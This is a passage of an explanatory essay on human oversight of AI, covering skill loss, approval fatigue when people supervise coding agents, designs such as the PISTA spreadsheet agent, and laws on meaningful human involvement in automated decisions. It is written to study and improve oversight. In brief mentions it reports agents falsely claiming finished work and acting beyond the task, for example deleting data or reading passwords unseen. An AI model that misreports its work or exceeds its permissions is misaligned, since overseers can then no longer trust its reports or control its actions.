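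Other experiments have found both benefits and harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. Access to an assistant raised participants' later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they had to work alone. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In both cases people chose how to use the AI, so the results only suggest that the type of use made the difference, but the pattern matches what Shen and Tamkin saw.

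### When losing a skill matters

People have always given up skills that tools replaced, often without harm. Someone with a calculator may forget how to work out a square root by hand, but if the calculator shows 37 as the square root of 1,369, she can check by multiplying 37 by 37. She can also see that the answer must lie between 30 and 40, whose squares are 900 and 1,600. Checking takes multiplication and a sense of size, and she can keep both while forgetting the method the calculator replaced.

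Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues accept this reasoning up to a point. They hold that the abilities a person should keep depend on her role, and they do not want people to be as independent of AI as possible. Someone who has to supervise a system, challenge it or recover from its failures needs to keep the skills to do so. Losing a skill that the machine has replaced is therefore harmless only if she doesn't need it to check the machine or take over from it.

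Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction for programmers. They expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as AI writes more code, but a reviewer still has to read code, find errors and understand the ideas behind it. The distinction is harder to make in colonoscopy, because a doctor has to do the same task as the software to find what it missed.

The loan officer can forget how to add columns of figures without harming anyone. But she can't question a score unless she notices that the shopkeeper's takings fell for only four months and thinks to ask why. She learned to do that by reading accounts, and a new colleague who has only seen scores may never learn it.

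The bank could leave the checking to a second program or a few specialists. Most officers would then no longer need the skill, but someone would still have to recognise when the second program was wrong. Bainbridge raised the same difficulty about alarm systems, which operators rely on to notice faults but which can also fail.

The bank's ordinary results would not show the loss while the software was right. To find it, the bank would have to hide the score on some applications and ask its officers to judge them on their own.

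## How can a person direct an AI agent's work?

Suppose the manager gives an AI agent a folder of files instead of building her own spreadsheet, and asks whether the firm should go ahead with the project. The agent finds two sales forecasts and uses the later one. It fills in a missing figure for the fourth year with the average of the other three years, takes a discount rate of 8 per cent from an old memo, and builds the spreadsheet. Ten minutes later she has a net present value of −6 and a page of clear prose recommending that she reject the project.

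She can still click on every formula, but no cell shows that there was a second forecast. To judge the result, she has to work out what choices the agent faced. She may also need to know what else it did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that an agent writing software can delete data or read passwords without leaving a trace in the finished code. The agent's own account may not help much. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 41 per cent said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

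### Two jobs at once

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising today's agents wears down the people who do it.

The argument starts with the user's double role. At a bank, one person applies for a loan and another approves it. A manager directing an agent fills both roles, because she wants the analysis finished and is also expected to stop the agent if it goes wrong. Each check delays her own work.

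She also has too much to check. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. To approve a single step properly, she would have to remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee the step's consequences. Mitchell and colleagues think that people in this position take shortcuts. They cite a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

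The last step of the argument applies Bainbridge's irony to agents, claiming that as people hand over more of the work, they lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in. This step is the least certain. The studies of doctors and programmers don't show a lasting loss of skill, and they tested simpler tools than agents that work alone for an hour. The evidence on attention is stronger.

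### What happens when an agent asks permission

Many agents stop to ask the user for permission before taking a risky step. After repeated requests, people may start to approve them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would do the same if that share of the requests were fine. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of those testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it.

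Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so it can't be the main reason they missed them. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check.

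People did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions one at a time stopped 60 per cent of those that went beyond the task. The two experiments used different actions and settings, so their results can't be compared directly, but they suggest that the share of such actions that people stop depends heavily on what they are asked to approve.

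Some of an agent's requests for permission are almost impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the request doesn't show. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and the user's review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, since they might otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of the 80, the request gave the user too little information.

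Being careful in general doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving an agent's actions. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70 per cent against 43). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more. But developers who looked at a list of the exact changes to the code approved several of the riskier actions less freely. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

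Often the only alternative commercial agents offer to constant requests for permission is a second AI system that reviews each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that users may have little or no control over this reviewer. Claude Code has used one by default on several of its plans since August 2026, although Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If people catch as little as its experiment suggests, they may lose little safety by giving up the requests. But the reviewer is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Choosing the later of two sales forecasts is none of these, so the manager would still not hear about it.

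### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let an agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards this as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.

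Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may be right, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Not every interruption is a correction, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct something (32 per cent of cases), but in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

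The same study looked at agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI system that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. About 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. The data cover only Anthropic's models, from late 2025 to early 2026.

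Anthropic had found that its agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company, found the opposite. It used almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public, most of them using Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, while people interrupted it in 4.5 per cent. The two groups of users differ, so each result could be right for its own group, but the *SWE-chat* result gives less reason to rely on an agent to ask when it is unsure.

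In both sets of data, how often people object depends heavily on what they are responding to:

| What the person responds to | How often they object | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A request to run one command | 3% of requests | Anthropic |
| A plan for the work | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| An agent in the middle of its work | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| What the agent has just done | about 46% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |

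Part of the difference is expected, since most commands are harmless and a plan leaves more to disagree about. But people who approve nearly every command still judge whether the agent is doing what they want. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run something risky. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred an agent to check in at key milestones.

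Developers can object often and still miss problems. In 41 per cent of the public sessions, agents wrote practically all the code that developers kept. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways. Still, a developer may never notice that a form lets a stranger read the database, because this is harder to see than a misplaced button.

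### When approvals become training data

Companies train language models partly on people's reactions to the models' output. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. A tired user might approve a plan because it is fluent and short. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours such plans. They are easier to approve without thinking, so the next user checks even less. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever a company measures approval but wants well-checked, correct work.

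How little an approval may be worth can be worked out from Anthropic's experiment. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an action is safe, after approval = odds before × P(approve if safe) / P(approve if dangerous)

Suppose users approve 98 per cent of safe actions. Early in a session they also approve about 83 per cent of dangerous ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that the action is safe by 0.98/0.83, or about 1.2. After 50 requests they approve 95 per cent of dangerous actions, and the multiplier falls to about 1.03, so an approval is almost no evidence of safety. If a reviewer caught 90 per cent of the dangerous actions, their approval would multiply the odds by nearly 10. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep clicking "allow" because they are tired or have a deadline, so a tool shouldn't infer that they want it to decide next time.

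No one has yet shown the whole loop at work in agents, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential one. The best evidence for part of it comes from chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really hers, or act in ways that don't fit her values. In one of their invented examples, a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, she has acted against her values without changing her mind.

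Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked the chatbot what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged, and later expressed regret in remarks such as "it wasn't me".

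These rates measure the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom shows what the person did next. Signs that someone had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations. That figure is probably too low, since people don't always come back to say so. The study covers chats, not agents at work. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which matters for the feedback loop. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

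### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for her to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also cite early brain-scan evidence and developers' complaints, but neither is strong evidence yet. People do seem to adapt, since the usage data show that experienced users change how they supervise. It is unknown whether they supervise better, because interruption rates don't measure how many errors people missed.

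Others expect better explanations and fuller logs to be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a person needs attention to use an explanation, and she is running out of it. An explanation can also be wrong, or persuade her too early. Similarly, in the nursing study, highlighted notes did little to protect people from bad predictions.

The third objection is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has demonstrated this, and that different users want conflicting things. The second point seems stronger. Even a perfectly obedient and competent agent would have to ask or be told which forecast the manager believes, so she has to direct it even if she never has to restrain it.

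### A spreadsheet agent that stops and waits

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent that runs in a panel beside an Excel sheet. It tries to bring such choices to the user while she can still change them.

Before it starts, PISTA lists its planned actions and assumptions, such as how to treat missing values, and the user can edit the list. It then works in steps, pausing whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. It groups smaller operations so that it doesn't pause too often. At each pause, it explains what it did and why, and shows the formula with the cells it reads from and writes to. A formula that fills 500 cells therefore appears once, with its explanation, instead of as 500 highlighted cells.

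The user can ask a question about the step or type a correction that applies only to it. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old one. The manager could replace the average that the agent used for the fourth year with her own estimate, then switch between the two versions to see whether the decision changes.

The idea for the branches came from a first study, in which eight people used an early version to plan how to restock a food warehouse. All of them liked being able to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do it because they couldn't tell how that would affect later steps.

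In the second study, 16 people each did one financial task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down agent, which made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The participants were between 21 and 31, and most were graduate students.

| Average result | With PISTA | With the stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session, by the user or the tool | 2.12 | 1.75 |
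| Details in the user's explanation of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per request | 13 | 28 |

The clearest gain from PISTA was in users' understanding of what the agent had done. When Sabouri and colleagues asked people to explain the agent's work, PISTA's users mentioned more steps, reasons and formulas, and a difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.015). Twelve of the 16 participants also felt more ownership of the result.

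The sample is too small to show whether PISTA led to better spreadsheets. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that the true effect on requirements met could be between a loss of about 20 percentage points and a gain of nearly 30. The difference in problems found is small, about one extra problem in every three sessions. Each person worked with both agents, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two separate groups of eight, but 16 young, frequent users of AI aren't representative of office workers in general.

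Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better tools for reviewing finished work are not enough. Their experiment didn't test this. The agent they compared with PISTA gave its users only a summary, so PISTA's formulas and explanations may have helped regardless of when users saw them. To test whether timing matters, a researcher would have to give a second group the same explanations, formulas and branches after the agent had finished.

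The trust that PISTA created also calls for some caution. People trusted it more than the other agent, and one said they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Yet with either agent, people met only about half of the requirements. Only six of the 16 used the display of formulas, which would have helped them most to check the logic themselves. Taking part could weaken a person's oversight if it makes her feel that she has checked the work when she hasn't.

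### Making people think first

PISTA makes it easier to think about an agent's choices, but doesn't require it. Cognitive forcing goes further by making quick approval harder. In the best-known version, the person gives her own answer before she sees the machine's, so the machine's answer can't shape hers. This suits a doctor reading a scan better than a person directing an agent, who has often delegated the task because she hasn't worked out an answer. The manager could still write down beforehand which forecast she trusts, what discount rate she would use and what would make her reject the project. She could then compare the agent's choices with her own, even if she had no idea what the final figure would be.

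Other designs raise questions for the person after the machine has answered. In 2025 Ian Drosos, Advait Sarkar and colleagues studied "provocations", short comments that raise objections to an AI system's output. Critiquing software of the 1990s raised objections to the person's answer instead. For important approvals, Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar prompts, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The manager's honest reply might be that she assumed there was only one forecast. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output.

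People don't like these designs, which is a serious practical drawback. Sabouri and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced people's overreliance on AI, but people preferred the less demanding systems, with which they did worse. A company that chose its design by asking users which one they liked would probably pick the wrong one. Sabouri and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that offers a way to reduce this conflict. In it, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking easy, and tended to accept the answer when checking took more effort than it seemed to be worth.

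Checking also takes time, but how much depends on the design. If an agent makes 200 requests in a session and the manager spends 15 seconds on each, checking takes 50 minutes, mostly on commands she can't judge. Ten two-minute pauses at the choices that affect the result would take 20 minutes. Sabouri and colleagues did not measure time, so it isn't known how much PISTA's pauses add. In the public coding sessions, people and agents who wrote code together took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 lines, compared with 10.7 when the agent wrote nearly everything. These figures are encouraging, but they leave out any work the developers did before or after the session.

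A few companies already try to save people's attention for the decisions that matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, and that Amazon lets people change the details of a proposed action as well as approve it. Someone must then decide in advance which actions count as high-impact, and people may not be good at that. Among the first 94 participants in the experiment on overreaching agents, those who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

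### What an employer can arrange

An employer can arrange some remedies beforehand, so that they don't depend on the person being alert at the right moment. Mitchell and colleagues list breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. Nobody has yet tested most of these with agents. Breaks and rotation should help with fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so a rested reviewer would still need a request she could understand.

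Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate two roles that an agent's user now combines: benefiting from the output and approving it. Someone who doesn't benefit would approve it, and the employer would stop rewarding that person for speed or volume. The manager's firm could have a colleague in finance review the agent's choices before she acts on them. Such review seems to be uncommon among developers, since only 21 per cent of those Wu and colleagues surveyed relied on another developer to review an agent's code.

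An employer can test whether any of this works by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A few would be enough to detect a reviewer who has stopped reading, because someone who normally catches 60 per cent of errors would miss five in a row only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵). Mitchell and colleagues would respond to such misses with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that this is surveillance, and that an employer could use the records to judge performance. Reviewers who feared that might learn to look for the planted errors, which may differ from the ones an agent makes.

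## When does the law say that a person decided?

Companies often face extra legal duties when software makes a decision about someone, and fewer or none when it only helps a person decide. The shopkeeper's bank therefore has a reason to say that its loan officer decides. Lawmakers need a test to tell the two situations apart, and some have had to work out which one covers spreadsheets and calculators.

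### Spreadsheets and calculators

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless they make sure it has been audited for bias and give the required notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. It excludes tools that neither materially affect people nor "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Its examples of excluded tools include junk email filters, firewalls, calculators, spreadsheets and databases.

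This wording leaves some doubt about a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants. An employer could argue that the law exempts spreadsheets by name. But such a spreadsheet supports a decision about the applicants, so it doesn't fit the description that the examples illustrate.

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology apply when a business uses computation on personal information to replace human decisions, or to "substantially replace" them. According to the National Law Review, they exempt spellcheckers, calculators, databases, spreadsheets and several other tools, "provided that they do not replace human decision making". Whether a spreadsheet is exempt therefore depends on how people use it.

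The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote these rules. An earlier draft gave the example of a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss. The final text drops the example but keeps the condition. One objector argued that the rules should not cover a company that decides "based solely on a calculator", even if deciding that way is unwise. The CPPA replied in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published responses to comments, that businesses could otherwise avoid the rules by letting an exempt tool replace a human decision.

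### The loan officer under both rules

Local Law 144 does not apply to the shopkeeper's loan, though it might apply if the bank used a similar score to choose which officers to promote. The payments news site PYMNTS reports that California's rules cover "significant decisions", which include granting or denying financial or lending services. Separate exemptions for some financial data could still exclude a particular loan.

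Under these rules, software substantially replaces a human decision if a business uses its output without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) sets out what involvement requires. The person must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

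An officer who sees "decline" and signs fails the second condition, even if she meets the other two. The bank would then have to assess the risks, notify applicants beforehand, let them opt out and give them access to information about its use of the software. The duties for automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The bank could not avoid them by calculating the score in a spreadsheet. But if the officer read the accounts, rang the shop and could approve the loan herself, these duties would not apply, even if she then made a mistake.

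The agency narrowed the rules before it adopted them. Earlier versions also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, warned that the opt-out might now apply only where software fully replaces a person's judgement. Others told the agency that companies had used minimal human involvement to avoid New York's law, and asked it to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency declined to add this requirement, replying that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it. A bank might struggle to prove that its officer spent that time if the officer handles ninety files a day.

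The agency also insists that a business cannot exempt itself from the rules through its own certification. But the business is the first to judge whether its reviewer meets the test. If it wrongly decides that the reviewer does, applicants get no notice and may never learn that there was anything to question.

California's *Government Code section 11546.45.5*, which concerns state bodies, covers software whose scores assist a human decision as well as software whose scores replace one, so careful human review does not take software outside the definition. However, the definition also includes many ordinary tools. It exempts calculators and databases but does not mention spreadsheets.

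### When a score is already a decision

In the EU, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but the company must provide safeguards.

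EU guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), add that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects breaking the rule with an €825 million fine on Uber.

The hardest cases involve a person who takes part in a decision but relies heavily on a score. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant credit, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of their score. SCHUFA gave the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights it used secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

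The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant's protection would have had a gap, because SCHUFA said it had decided nothing, and the lender, which had made the decision, didn't know how the score was calculated.

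*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the judgment as a significant shift, because lawyers had thought that any active human role took a decision outside Article 22. But the court only interpreted the article and left the German court to decide the case. "Strongly" is a matter of degree, and the court did not say how much attention from a lender's staff would be enough to take a decision outside the article.

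The shopkeeper's bank calculates its own score, so there is no gap between two companies in his case. By the same reasoning, though, if the officer signs whatever the software recommends, the decision happened when the software produced the score, and she only carried it out by signing.

### What the UK counts as meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, such as credit scoring. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

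The Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify. A bank may generally refuse loans automatically as long as it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

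The ICO, the regulator, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that the test is met only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the software's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not count.

The ICO studied employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most believed the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions. In one of its case studies, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button for each one.

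A single process can therefore include both human and automated decisions. If the loan officer reads the accounts of promising applicants but signs the refusals unread, she decides only the approvals and leaves the refusals to the software. The bank could truthfully report that she spends an average of five minutes on each file, even though no person decided to refuse the shopkeeper.

The ICO also says that designing or configuring the scoring model does not count as meaningful involvement, because the people who do it work long before anyone applies and cannot alter a particular result. The UK test requires a person to consider each case, unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, under which the bank's credit committee could have meaningful human control over refusals it never sees.

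The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If a loan officer had an "approve anyway" button but never pressed it, the button alone would keep the decision from counting as entirely automated under this test, though not under the ordinary one.

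The ordinary test may also change. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations that define particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement. The ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described that guidance as "forthcoming" on 13 November.

### What an overseer must be able to do

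Article 14 of the EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the design of the software. It requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, including most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

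- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the original Act, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for systems such as credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest.

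The list matches two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions well, since an overseer with all these abilities has the power to change a decision and knows enough to do so. It does much less to address her intentions. The bank could give the officer a clear display, good training and a working override button, and still give her a financial reason to sign refusals.

The provision on automation bias is also modest, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily protect people from it. Wrong suggestions from a language model misled even doctors who had taken a course on AI. Chiodo and colleagues also cite Laux and Ruschemeier, who argue that the Act's focus on the makers of AI systems does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the company that makes the scoring software can add a warning to the screen, but the bank requires the officer to clear ninety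 files a day.

### Six mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has examined why oversight fails even where someone has formally arranged it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) identifies six mistaken assumptions and gives an example of each:

| Mistaken assumption | Example |
|---|---|
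| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to recognise signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately after wrong AI suggestions |
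| Nothing is automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool that predicted reoffending, although officers had the final say |
| The supervisor has authority to decide | An advisory group could not alter the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two aircraft crashed |

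The fourth assumption matters most for the legal tests. The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation" wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it operated by itself and arrange effective oversight accordingly. This would reverse the usual starting point, in which a bank points to the officer's signature and the applicant must show that it meant little. But the EDPS says its paper does not interpret the law, so no bank has to adopt the presumption.

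The fifth assumption is about people who could find a mistake but not correct it. The exam algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but the exams regulator responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

The EDPS calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions. The ICO and the CPPA look instead at what the person does and whether she can change the outcome. The two approaches can conflict. In the studies where doctors reviewed a more accurate AI system's results and made them worse, the doctors could pass the ICO's test by considering each case properly but would still fail the EDPS's definition. Regulators can apply a test of conduct more easily because they don't have to establish which decisions were right.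 But a company can comply with such a test without protecting anyone from errors.

### Stopping, choosing and working together

Lawyers often write as if a person is either in the loop or not. Chiodo and colleagues propose a finer classification, which they take from the mathematics of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continue with the answer. In their version, the oracle is a person. A question is real if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and simply halting the machine doesn't count as a result. They then classify arrangements by how many real questions the machine asks:

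| Arrangement | Real questions | A driver with a route planner | The loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Accepts or rejects a single route | Can stop a refusal but not replace it with a loan |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Picks one of several routes | Chooses between refusing, approving and lending less |
| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no fixed limit | Helps to settle the destination, departure time and stops as the program plans | Corrects the takings for the roadworks, has the software recalculate and tries a smaller loan |

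The driver's entries in the table describe Chiodo and colleagues' own example, which also shows where the mathematics stops being a good guide to people. A driver can answer twenty yes-or-no questions about a journey, which have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers. In principle, a program could instead ask her to pick one set from a list of them all, but nobody could read a list that long.

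Chiodo and colleagues think the law generally treats trivial monitoring as automation and accepts an endpoint action as human involvement. They want regulators to name these arrangements in their guidance and to encourage involved interaction, because the person learns something about what the machine is doing from each real question. They admit that a long exchange can tire people, and that many small interactions may change very little.

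The classification describes what a person can do, which may differ from what she does. An officer with a working "approve anyway" button formally has an endpoint action, but if she signs every recommendation, the arrangement works like trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA case this way. A regulator would therefore need records of which recommendations people changed, as well as a diagram of the process.

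More involvement can also make responsibility harder to trace. If the officer signs once at the end, anyone can see what she contributed, but if she and the software exchange twenty questions and answers, a complete log may not show which answer led to a bad refusal. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. It seems to affect the bank's responsibility less than the officer's, because the bank chose the software, the questions and her workload regardless of how she answered.

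### A person to take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes while an employee sat at the wheel with nothing to do except watch. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, partly because its designers had not programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react.

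The employee was partly to blame, since she had been looking down for about six seconds and had allegedly been watching her phone. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Chiodo and colleagues report that legal liability still fell on her, not on Uber.

Regulators can stop companies from blaming the software. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously. The warning does not stop a company from blaming an employee instead.

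Lawmakers can create such positions without intending to. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists that divide work between people and machines. Policymakers add a person who is supposed to do well what an algorithm does badly, but overlook the new problems that the combination creates. The paper cites Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who counted more than forty government policies that require some human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Green proposes that institutions oversee government algorithms instead of individual reviewers.

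Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first decide what role the person should serve. She might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, accept liability, slow the process down or keep a job. These roles need different arrangements. An officer who is there to correct errors needs time and evidence. One who is there to accept liability needs only to be named, so her role costs the bank little but puts her at risk. Crootof and colleagues also suggest regulating the person and the machine as one system, as American regulators already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

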